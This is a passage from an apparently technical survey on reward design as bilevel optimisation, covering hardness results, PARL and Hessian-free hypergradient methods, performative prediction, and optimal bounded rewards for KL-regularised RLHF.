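| State–action pairs | Factor at $p = 0.1$ | Limit as $p$ approaches 0 |
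|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 501 | 1,000 |

The theorem concerns the worst case as problems grow, so an algorithm may still do well on a particular MDP with 10,000 pairs. Even so, this is much worse than with bonuses, where overspending by a few percent was enough for trees.

The proof turns a covering puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to decide, given $3k$ objects and a list of three-object sets, whether some $k$ of the sets together contain all the objects. In the MDP, each object becomes a state with a forbidden action. Each set becomes a later state, which the follower can reach by an allowed action from any of the set's three objects. At first, the allowed actions lead to slightly too little reward to keep the follower from choosing the forbidden ones. Raising the reward at one set's state by 1 fixes this for all three of its objects.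 So if the puzzle has a solution, $k$ such changes are enough, and together they have Euclidean norm $\sqrt{k}$.

Two further features of the construction stop the designer from taking shortcuts. First, an additional state has a forbidden action that leads to a randomly chosen set, and this action becomes tempting if the raises add up to more than about $k$. Second, there are many copies of this state and of the objects' states, so repairing them one by one requires a reward change much larger than $\sqrt{k}$.

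Suppose the objects are the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The designer can raise the reward at {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, at a cost of 1.41. If {2,5,6} replaces {4,5,6}, no two sets cover all six numbers, and the designer has to start on the copies. This is easy to see with three sets, but no known method is fast for every long list.

The proof depends on several earlier states leading to the same later states. Banihashem and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy when actions don't affect which state comes next. The follower then takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so the designer can treat each state separately. In each one, the designer picks the allowed action with the highest original reward, raises that reward, and lowers any others that are too high.

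Suppose that a state has an allowed action worth 4 and a forbidden action worth 6, and that the allowed action must lead by 1. The smallest change is to raise the allowed action to 5.5 and lower the forbidden one to 4.5, which has size $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}$, or 2.12. Lowering only the forbidden action, to 3, would be a change of size 3. In general, the required lead is $\epsilon/\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the follower spends in the state. Rarely visited states need a larger lead because a mistake there reduces the follower's total reward only slightly, so a near-optimal policy could still make it.

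For other MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues offer a local search. It starts from the best policy that avoids the forbidden actions, looks for changes to that policy that would let the designer induce it with a smaller change to the reward, and accepts only improvements. They tested it on a small grid where the follower earns 10 for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. They scored each solution by the size of the reward change minus the policy's performance under the original reward, so lower is better. Leading the follower around the grass to its original goal scored 9.46, while the local search sent the follower to a less valuable goal and scored 7.92. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible score.

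### Rewards with only a few values

The designer in these problems can add only limited bonuses or make limited changes to an existing reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) drop this restriction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and ask whether any reward produces the desired behaviour. In one version of their problem, the designer lists the acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. For some lists, no such reward exists. For example, suppose the acceptable policies in a grid are the four that always move in the same direction. No reward based only on the current position and move can make all four optimal without also making some other policy optimal.

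If a suitable reward exists, a linear program finds one in polynomial time. The expected total reward of a policy is $\sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $m$ is the policy's occupancy measure. Because $m$ is fixed for a given policy, the requirement that one policy have a higher expected total reward than another is a linear inequality in $r$.

This does not contradict the hardness result for forbidden actions, because the running time is polynomial in the length of the designer's list, which can be very long. If 20 states have two allowed actions each, the list contains over a million acceptable policies, but a rule about forbidden actions can describe them in a few lines. The hardness result also depends on the penalty for changing the reward. Without it, Banihashem and colleagues' designer could choose any acceptable policy and attach a very large reward to its actions.

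Abel and colleagues also prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values. In the proof, the values are 0 and 1, and the designer specifies which policies should beat which. The follower chooses one action, which leads at random to one of several final states, and the reward depends only on that state.

These comparisons can encode a logic puzzle in which each variable must be true or false. Each variable has a "true" final state, a "false" final state, and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer requires this action to be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have reward 1. If the puzzle requires at least one of three variables to be true, another action leads to their "true" states with equal probability, and the designer requires it to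 be better than a guaranteed reward of 0. Finding rewards that meet all these requirements therefore means solving the puzzle.

If the designer can use any number as a bonus, the difficulty disappears, because giving 0.5 to each of the variables' final states meets all the requirements whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

### The hardness of bilevel programs in general

Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when both players' objectives and constraints are linear. According to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable* (2025), the problem remains NP-hard when the players have exactly opposite interests, and also under pessimistic tie-breaking. Checking whether a given solution is locally optimal is also NP-hard. Buchheim has since proved that the yes-or-no version belongs to NP, so it is no harder than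 the knapsack problem in this classification.

The leader in a matrix game could avoid this difficulty by solving one linear program for each follower action. That works when the follower has ten actions, but a follower in an MDP with 20 states and two actions per state has over a million deterministic policies, and each additional state doubles that number.

A small example shows how a linear bilevel program can contain yes-or-no decisions. The leader chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The follower then chooses the largest $y$ that exceeds neither $x$ nor $1-x$, and the leader incurs a heavy penalty for $y$. If the leader chose both numbers, it could take $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0$. But the follower would answer $x = 0.5$ with $y = 0.5$, so the leader can avoid the penalty only by choosing exactly 0 or exactly 1. With many such pairs, the leader has to make many yes-or-no choices, like someone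 deciding which items to pack in a knapsack.

Nonlinear problems can be harder still. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that bilevel programs made of polynomials are at least one level above NP in a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. At that level, probably no polynomial-time method can even check a proposed solution, since checking requires confirming that the follower has no better reply. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) places linear bilevel programs with whole-number variables at the same level.

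Bolte and colleagues conclude that the follower's problem needs some regularity for bilevel optimisation to be manageable. A KL penalty provides some by making the best response unique and letting it change smoothly with the reward, but the smoothed knapsack problem shows that this isn't always enough.

### Do these results apply to RLHF?

In the hardness proofs for reward design, the designer knows what it wants but can't offer whatever reward it likes. An RLHF developer is in nearly the opposite position. It can increase rewards freely, so it has no budget to divide, and Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that a leader with unlimited bonuses can induce any policy. In single-turn RLHF, the response also doesn't affect the next prompt, so the developer can treat each prompt separately, as in the easy case for forbidden actions.

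If the developer knew $U$ and used no KL penalty, $r = U$ would be an optimal reward and no search would be needed. With a penalty, the developer could multiply $U$ by a large number to make the penalty matter less. Wang and colleagues rule this out by putting an upper bound on the reward, but their bound applies to each score separately, so prompts don't share a budget.

The difficulty here is that the developer doesn't know $U$. Somebody has to judge answer C in the three-response example to find out that it is worthless, and a faster computer would not change that. The NP-hardness theorems are therefore little reason for an RLHF developer to settle for a fitted reward.

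The positive results don't directly help much either. Their algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If each response is an action, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, which is far too many for an algorithm to consider one by one.

Longer tasks alone don't make the problem hard again. An agent that writes and runs code for hours affects its later states, but if the developer knew the true utility of every step and used it as the reward, the agent's best policy would again be the best one for the developer. The problem could become hard if the developer has to correct an existing reward with the smallest possible change, perhaps to avoid disturbing behaviour that is already good. Banihashem and colleagues studied this problem, and their theorem applies if the task is a finite MDP and the developer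 measures change as they do. They proved no similar result for a neural reward model, where the developer changes the network's weights rather than individual rewards.

The limited budget can also be human attention. In the earlier spot-check calculation, a fine of 8 deterred the policy from giving answer C if the developer checked slightly more than 10% of responses. Suppose a training run has three kinds of prompt, each with its own exploit like C, and will produce 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 responses to them. Deterring the exploits takes a little over 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 checks, and without a KL penalty, fewer checks on any one kind achieve nothing. A developer with time for 6,100 checks faces the knapsack problem from the start of this section. A larger fine would reduce the number of checks needed, if the training procedure can handle it. Knapsack problems have good approximate solutions,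 so the harder task would probably be finding the exploits.

Developers often use pass–fail rewards. For a single answer, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 is enough to make a correct answer optimal. Abel and colleagues' proof relies on actions with random outcomes and a long list of required comparisons between policies. Agents do take actions with uncertain outcomes, such as searching the web, but their developers mostly need the best policy to be acceptable and don't need to rank the others. The theorem doesn't establish whether this weaker requirement is also hard to meet with pass–fail rewards.

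Limits on what the reward model can represent are a more serious source of hardness, because they matter even in single-turn RLHF with a known $U$. Suppose each prompt has one good and one bad response, and the reward must be a weighted sum of features such as the response's length and the number of sources it cites. Without a penalty, the policy gives whichever response scores higher. An anticipating reward therefore needs the weights that score the good response higher for as many prompts as possible. This is the densest hemisphere problem, which David Johnson and Franco Preparata proved NP-hard in 1978 for an unlimited number of features.

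The fitted reward is easy to find in the same setting because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent will find the global minimum. Anticipating the policy's response is harder here than fitting the data, although a linear program will find perfect weights if any exist.

It is unclear how much this matters for real reward models. A large neural network can represent many more rankings than a weighted sum of given features, so it may be able to rank the good response first in almost every case. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. Training a neural network to fit data is NP-hard in general too, but developers routinely do it with gradient methods, which search only for a local solution.

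## PARL: training the reward model through the policy's response

A developer can also use gradients to train a reward model for the behaviour it will produce, if they can calculate how a small change in the reward alters the trained policy. Chakraborty and colleagues derived this calculation in *PARL*, and their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods in robot simulations. But in their version of RLHF, the developer tries to predict people's choices between the new policy's outputs, and a policy can make those choices easy to predict without having high true utility.

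### The bilevel program

Write $\nu$ for the parameters of the reward model and $\theta$ for those of the policy. The designer's problem is

$$\max_{\nu}\; G\big(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_{\theta}\, V(\nu,\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the policy's expected total learned reward, and $G$ is whatever the designer cares about, measured on trajectories of the trained policy. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, which in single-turn RLHF is a prompt and a response. $V$ and $G$ can be quite different. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a robot arm learns to carry parts to a workbench, and the designer places the workbench where the trained arm will use the least energy.

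For RLHF, they choose

$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\ell_\nu(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big],$$

where the policy $\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}$ produces both trajectories and $\ell_\nu$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice between them. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, but the comparisons now come from the policy that the reward itself produces.

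Earlier methods alternate between two steps. They train the policy for a while, then collect comparisons of its trajectories and refit the reward model. Each refit treats the comparisons as fixed data, although a new reward will lead to a new policy and so to different comparisons. The full gradient has an extra term for this effect:

$$\nabla_\nu G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu \ell_\nu\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\nu\,\nabla_\nu\log\big(\rho_\nu(\tau_1)\,\rho_\nu(\tau_2)\big)\big],$$

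where $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ is the probability that the trained policy produces $\tau$. An ordinary refit uses only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\nu \ell_\nu]$. The extra term raises the probability of pairs on which the reward model predicts the human choice well.

### Differentiating the best response

To calculate the extra term, the designer needs to know how $\theta^*$ changes with $\nu$. By the chain rule,

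$$\frac{dG}{d\nu}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial \nu}+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}.$$

This is the *hypergradient*, the derivative of the leader's objective that accounts for how the follower's best response changes. The designer can estimate $\partial G/\partial\theta$ with ordinary policy-gradient methods, but $d\theta^*/d\nu$ is harder to estimate.

At the policy's optimum, no small change in $\theta$ raises the learned reward, so

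$$\nabla_\theta V\big(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)\big)=0.$$

This holds for every $\nu$, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as $\nu$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\nu$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu}\,\nabla^2_{\theta}V=0.$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V$ describes how a change in the reward's parameters alters the gradient that the policy follows. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta V$ is the *Hessian*, which describes how $V$ curves around the optimum. Solving for $d\theta^*/d\nu$ and substituting the result into the chain rule gives

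$$\frac{dG}{d\nu}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial\nu}-\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}.$$

Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and $V=\nu\theta-\theta^2$. Its best response is $\theta^*=\nu/2$. The mixed derivative is 1 and the curvature is −2, so the formula gives $d\theta^*/d\nu=1/2$, which matches differentiating $\nu/2$ directly. If the designer wants $\theta$ to be 3, with $G=-(\theta-3)^2$, and currently has $\nu=2$, then $\theta^*=1$ and $\partial G/\partial\theta=4$. The hypergradient is $4\times 1/2=2$, so the designer should raise $\nu$. If $V$ had less curvature, the same change in the reward would move the policy further.

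Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, runs several policy-gradient steps, calculates the hypergradient as if the policy had reached its optimum, and takes one step on the reward. It repeats the cycle with the new reward.

### The cost of the Hessian and the assumptions behind the proof

A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. For the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the Hessian would have about $1.7\times10^{18}$. Software can solve the equation without storing or inverting the whole matrix, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. But each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations, and the method may need many of them if $V$ curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Wei and colleagues call inverting the Hessian at every iteration computationally demanding and often impractical.

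Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for the Hessian also leaves out a term. If every action earns a reward of 1, the policy can't affect its expected reward, so the Hessian must be zero. But for a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability and has the log-odds as its parameter, their formula gives −0.25. The missing term, a product of log-probability gradients, adds the 0.25 needed to bring the total to zero. The three-step derivation does not depend on this formula, and the experiments may not either, since they used standard software for differentiating through training and approximations that avoid second derivatives.

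The convergence proof needs the following assumptions.

- The policy has a unique best response to every reward.
- The squared gradient of $V$ is always at least some fixed multiple of the policy's shortfall from the optimum. This is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, and it means that training can't stall on a plateau or a lower peak.
- The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure its curvature in different directions, stay away from zero. Otherwise its inverse could become arbitrarily large.
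- The designer can obtain the exact gradients and second derivatives instead of estimating them from samples.

Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, the squared size of the hypergradient, averaged over $T$ reward updates, falls in proportion to $1/T$. The proof lets the number of policy steps grow from one update to the next. It shows that the algorithm approaches a point where the hypergradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum.

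Chakraborty and colleagues say that common policy types satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) object that researchers have established only a weaker version for reinforcement learning, in which the multiple can vary from one policy to another. For the two-action policy, no fixed positive multiple works. If one action earns 1 more than the other and the policy takes the better action with probability $p$, the squared gradient divided by the shortfall is $p^2(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

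Without a KL or entropy penalty, the exact best response is usually a single action, and a small change in the reward doesn't change it. The true hypergradient through the policy is therefore zero almost everywhere, much like the flat payoff with jumps in the knapsack problem. Adding either penalty removes this difficulty.

### When a stationary point is not a best response

The derivation replaces "the policy is optimal" with "the gradient of $V$ is zero". Economists call this the *first-order approach* and have known since the 1970s that it can go wrong. In their version, an employer designs a pay scheme for a worker whose effort the employer can't observe. Requiring the effort to be the worker's best choice is awkward, so the employer requires only that slightly more or less effort would not make the worker better off. James Mirrlees pointed out that a level of effort can meet this condition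 without being the worker's best choice, so the employer may choose a pay scheme expecting one level of effort and get quite another.

The following example is similar to one that Mirrlees used. A policy chooses a number $x$, and the learned reward has a peak of height about 1 near $x=1$ and a peak of height about $z$ near $x=-1$:

$$V(z,x)=e^{-(x-1)^2}+z\,e^{-(x+1)^2}.$$

The designer wants $x$ to be 1 but also $z$ to stay close to 2, its value in an existing reward, so the designer's loss is $(x-1)^2+(z-2)^2$.

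| Height $z$ | Policy's choice $x$ | Learned reward | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89, a local peak | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.98, the best response | 2.02 | 3.92 |
| just below 1 | 0.96, the best response | 1.02 | 1.00 |

A designer who checks only that the gradient is zero will keep $z$ near 2 and expect a loss of about 0.01. A policy that finds its best response will choose −0.98 instead, and the loss will be 3.92. The designer should have lowered $z$ to just under 1.

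William Rogerson gave conditions in 1985 under which the first-order approach is valid. Roughly, higher output must be evidence of higher effort, and effort must have diminishing returns in a certain sense. The worker's payoff then has only one peak. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition serves the same purpose in PARL by making every stationary point a global optimum. In single-turn RLHF with a KL penalty, the policy's objective is strictly concave in the response probabilities, so the approach is valid if the policy can represent any distribution. However, the objective is generally not concave in a neural network's weights.

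This problem may matter less for a trained policy than for a worker, because gradient training can stop at a local peak. If the policy starts near $x=1$ and takes small steps, it will stay near 0.89, as the first-order approach predicts. That prediction can fail when someone uses the same reward with another starting point or more exploration, as can happen with a published reward model.

### The robot experiments

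Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, including walking, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers, rather than people, compared trajectories by their true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes built in.

The main baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method that alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward. A second baseline combined PEBBLE with SURF, which adds artificial variations of the data, as well as labels that the reward model produces itself. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, and did so faster than either baseline. The largest reported reduction in the samples needed to solve a task was 63%. On the door task, after 500,000 simulator steps, the A-PARL policy opened the door while the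 PEBBLE policy got stuck.

These results suggest that accounting for the policy's response helps, but they compare whole algorithms and don't isolate the effect of the extra term in the gradient. Chakraborty and colleagues also limited how many artificial variations SURF could use, and they acknowledge that SURF could do considerably better with more. The simulated teachers' preferences came from the same reward that measured success, so these experiments have the same limitation as those with a gold model.

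### Algorithms without the Hessian

Later work has mostly tried to avoid the Hessian and the assumptions that come with it. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, turn the two-level problem into a single one by adjusting the reward and the policy together. They maximise

$$G(\nu,\theta)-\lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'}V(\nu,\theta')-V(\nu,\theta)\Big),$$

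which penalises the policy for falling short of its best response. The gradient of the penalty needs no second derivatives. It needs only the average of $\nabla_\nu r$ under the current policy and under a policy trained to be nearly optimal for the current reward.

A larger $\lambda$ enforces the best response more strictly but slows the algorithm. If $G$ lies between −1 and 1, $\lambda=100$ keeps the policy's shortfall at an exact solution to at most 0.02. Any shortfall favours the designer, because $\theta$ is chosen partly for its effect on $G$. A policy trained on the reward alone might fall short in a different way, like the nearly optimal follower in the grid example.

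Shen and colleagues also point out a link to *Direct Preference Optimization*. With one response per prompt and a KL penalty, the designer can write the reward in terms of its optimal policy and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry loss. This gives that paper's loss, except that the comparisons come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective. The best response then has a known form that can be differentiated directly, without a Hessian. The paper's algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), estimates the hypergradient from the policy's trajectories and works with any training method that brings the policy close enough to the optimum.

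The same idea gives a short formula for single-turn RLHF with a KL penalty. Differentiating the logarithm of the closed form for $\pi_r$ gives

$$\nabla_\nu\log\pi_r(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\nu r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla_\nu r]\Big),$$

and therefore

$$\nabla_\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[U]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_r}\big(U,\nabla_\nu r\big).$$

If $\nu$ is the list of scores, raising the score of response $y$ changes the mean true utility at the rate $\pi_r(y)\,(U(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[U])/\beta$. The following calculation gives this rate for answer C under reward model 1 from the three-response example.

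| $\beta$ | Share of C | Change in mean $U$ per point added to C's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | 66.6% | −1.07 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | −0.03 |

The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to C's score is 0.04 at every $\beta$, because it depends only on the old data. At $\beta=0.2$ the hypergradient pushes that score down much more strongly. At $\beta=0.1$ it is weak again, because the policy almost always outputs C and a small change in the score makes little difference. A designer using the hypergradient should therefore start before the policy has fully exploited the reward.

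Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid where the designer could place penalties on squares to steer an agent through a particular square. The agent had one of two goals, chosen at random. HPGD found penalties that worked when the agent's goal normally led it elsewhere, while the two other algorithms succeeded only for the easier goal. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to the noise in HPGD's estimates, which can help it escape local optima.

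Yang and colleagues extended the calculation to a learned reward in longer tasks, again with an entropy bonus and without second derivatives. They compared their method with several others on video games and simulated robots, using 3,000 pairs of trajectories per run. The table shows the average true return over five seeds for two Atari games (BeamRider and Seaquest) and a walking robot.

| Training method | BeamRider | Seaquest | Walker |
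|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating refits | 6,125 | 562 | 2,389 |
| Shen and colleagues' penalty | 6,798 | 651 | 2,258 |
| HPGD | 7,504 | 728 | 2,488 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 8,460 | 747 | 2,996 |
| Training on the true reward | 9,780 | 891 | 4,553 |

Their method beat the alternating refits on all six tasks they tried, though on BeamRider its results varied by about 2,000 points between seeds. They did not include PARL in the comparison.

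Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement of a unique best response. Wei and colleagues allow several followers, each with several best responses, and use only first derivatives, but they assume that followers break ties in the leader's favor. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the designer's objective by the policy that a particular training procedure returns, whether or not that policy is optimal. *Stackelberg POMDP* similarly allows for unfinished training.

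To avoid differentiating through the training run, Saxena and Aggarwal replace each reward with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The reward model's parameters then affect training only through these probabilities. The designer can run the training, see how good the resulting policy is, and make the random rewards that led to good policies more likely. The method doesn't need a Hessian, but it needs a great deal of data. In their general bound, the number of samples grows roughly as the eighth power of the inverse of the error, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many.

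### Predictable comparisons and good answers

These algorithms can optimise any suitable $G$, so the choice of $G$ matters at least as much as the method. PARL's objective for RLHF is to predict human choices between the new policy's outputs, and Shen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also use it. Chakraborty and colleagues present this as the correct objective because it measures the reward model on the outputs that matter. But it doesn't measure how good those outputs are.

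In the three-response example, a policy trained on reward model 1 without a penalty answers C every time. Every comparison is then between two copies of C, so people choose at random, and the reward model correctly predicts even odds. The loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 per comparison, the same as if the policy always gave the best answer.

The objective can even prefer a mixture of good and bad answers to consistently good ones. Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss this, but a short calculation shows it. Suppose the policy can give an excellent answer or a bad one, and people prefer the excellent answer 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this means a utility gap of $\log 19$, or 2.94. A reward model that predicts these odds perfectly has an average loss of

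$$-0.95\log 0.95-0.05\log 0.05\approx 0.199$$

on a pair with one answer of each kind. On a tie it still loses 0.693. A policy that always gives the excellent answer produces only ties. If it gives the bad answer half the time, half its pairs are ties and the average loss falls to 0.446. A lower loss means a higher $G$, so the objective favours the policy with half the mean utility.

The designer chooses only the reward, so we still need to check whether a reward that leads to such a mixture is optimal under the objective. Suppose the base policy gives the two answers equally often, $\beta=1$, and the bad answer has a utility of 0.

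| Reward gap between the answers | Share of bad answers | Loss on a mixed pair | Average loss | Mean $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.47 |
| 1.15 | 24% | 0.333 | 0.561 | 2.24 |
| 2.94 | 5% | 0.199 | 0.646 | 2.80 |

The true gap of 2.94 predicts mixed pairs best, but PARL's objective is highest at a gap of about 1.15. At that gap, the reward model predicts each mixed pair less accurately, but the policy produces far more mixed pairs and fewer ties. The bad answer also becomes almost five times as common as it is under the true gap. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ does not solve the problem. The true gap would then practically eliminate the bad answer, but the objective is highest at a gap of about 0.15, which leaves the bad answer at 18%.

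Ordinary refitting would find the true gap here if the data contained enough mixed pairs. It treats the comparisons as fixed, so it doesn't favor reward models that would make them easier to predict. Ignoring the policy's response therefore leads to the better policy in this example.

The same difference between solutions appears in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that arise when people use it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. In the earlier example, the stable gap is 2.94 and the optimal gap is 1.15. Perdomo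 and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex and the predictions influence the data only weakly, but policy optimisation is meant to influence the data strongly.

The flaw may not matter much in practice. Robot trajectories are rarely exact ties, the algorithms don't optimise $G$ fully, and looking for distinguishable trajectories may help a policy explore. On BeamRider, Yang and colleagues' reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, against about 85% for the alternating method, yet the policy trained with it scored higher, which they attribute to exploration. With accuracy this close to chance, the method is very unlikely to have succeeded by making comparisons predictable.

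A designer could remove the preference for mixtures by subtracting the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, so that ties would add no loss. But estimating that unavoidable loss would require repeated judgments of the same pairs, and a policy that always answers C would still do as well as one that always answers A.

PARL's general program allows a better choice of $G$, such as the rate at which people prefer the new policy's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. If the references are all bad answers from the example above, a policy that always gives the excellent answer wins 95% of comparisons, one that gives it half the time wins 72.5%, and one that never gives it wins 50%. As the policy changes, the designer would need people to make these comparisons, or a model of their judgments that stays accurate on new answers.

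## Choosing a reward for a language model held close to its base model

Under a KL penalty, using the true utility as the reward is usually a mistake, even when the designer knows it. The penalty holds the policy close to its base model, so the policy only partly adjusts to the reward. Wang and colleagues found that the best reward for this situation, given a limit on how large the reward can be, has only two levels.

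### Rewards for limited agents

The idea that an agent may need a different reward from its designer's goal is older than RLHF. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined the *optimal reward function* for a learning agent as the one that leads it to do best by the designer's measure, averaged over the environments it might face. The search for this function became known as the *optimal reward problem*, also the title of a 2011 thesis by Jonathan Sorg.

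In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's measure was the number of time steps on which the animal wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't count toward this measure, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions on an agent that learned by trial and error for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalized thirst. The penalty had to be small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, because an animal penalized too heavily for thirst neglected its food.

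Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many moves ahead a simulated bird could plan as it looked for worms in three corridors. A bird that planned eight moves ahead could always find the way to the worm, so a reward of 1 per worm was already optimal. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever the reward. At planning depths in between, a bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two moves further.

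In another version, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate 600. With the best reward, it ate about 7,450, and a bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate 11,530.

Both experiments found good rewards by trying many of them. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a hypergradient instead, with approximations that avoid storing the Hessian. The designer supplies a primary reward that measures success and a hint that may be misleading, and the method learns how to combine them. In a pole-balancing task, adding a bad hint directly to the primary reward gave a score of 9, while the learned combination scored 476. Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add hints, scored 500 with the bad hint but only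 9 with a good one. (Its usual guarantee doesn't cover hints that depend on the agent's actions, as these did.)

Popular policy-gradient methods leave out a discount factor, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues also prove that a suitable change to the reward makes the updates correct on average.

### A base model with a strong habit

A KL penalty limits how far a language model can move from its base policy. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a political question that has two possible answers. The base policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $\beta$ is 1.

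If the designer uses these utilities as the reward, the one-point difference multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by $e$. The policy then gives it 23% of the time, for a mean utility of 1.23. If the designer instead uses rewards of 0 and 3, the odds are multiplied by $e^3$. The policy then gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, for a mean utility of 1.69. The second reward overstates the user's preference, which offsets the base policy's low probability of giving the neutral answer.

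How much this helps depends on $\beta$, much as the bonus for the bird depended on how far it could plan.

| $\beta$ | Mean utility with $U$ as the reward | Mean utility with rewards 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a very strong penalty neither reward achieves much, and with a very weak one $U$ itself is good enough.

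### Full reward above a threshold, none below

The designer in the example could replace 3 with 30, so Wang and colleagues require every score to lie between 0 and a bound $B$. Within that range, they look for the reward whose best response has the highest mean utility.

By the derivative in the section on PARL, raising a response's score raises the mean utility if the response is better than the policy's current average and lowers it if the response is worse. As long as a better-than-average response scores less than $B$, the designer can gain by raising its score. As long as a worse-than-average response scores more than 0, the designer can gain by lowering it. At the optimum, then,

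$$r^*(x,y)=\begin{cases}B & \text{if } U(x,y)>m(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } U(x,y)<m(x)\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}\big[U(x,y)\big].$$

The threshold $m(x)$ equals the policy's mean utility under this same reward. A student's grade average works similarly, since a new mark raises it only if the mark is higher than the average.

In the political example with $B=3$, the threshold must be 1.69. That lies between the two utilities, so the neutral answer gets a reward of 3 and the other gets 0, as before. No other threshold is consistent. A threshold below 1 would give both answers 3, and one above 2 would give both 0. In either case, the policy's average utility would stay at its base value of 1.10, which is neither below 1 nor above 2.

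With more than two responses, the optimal reward may favour several of them. Wang and colleagues give an example with five responses in which the best one is rare. Rewarding only that response yields a mean utility of 1.06, while a smoothed version of their reward, which also favours other good responses, yields 1.39.

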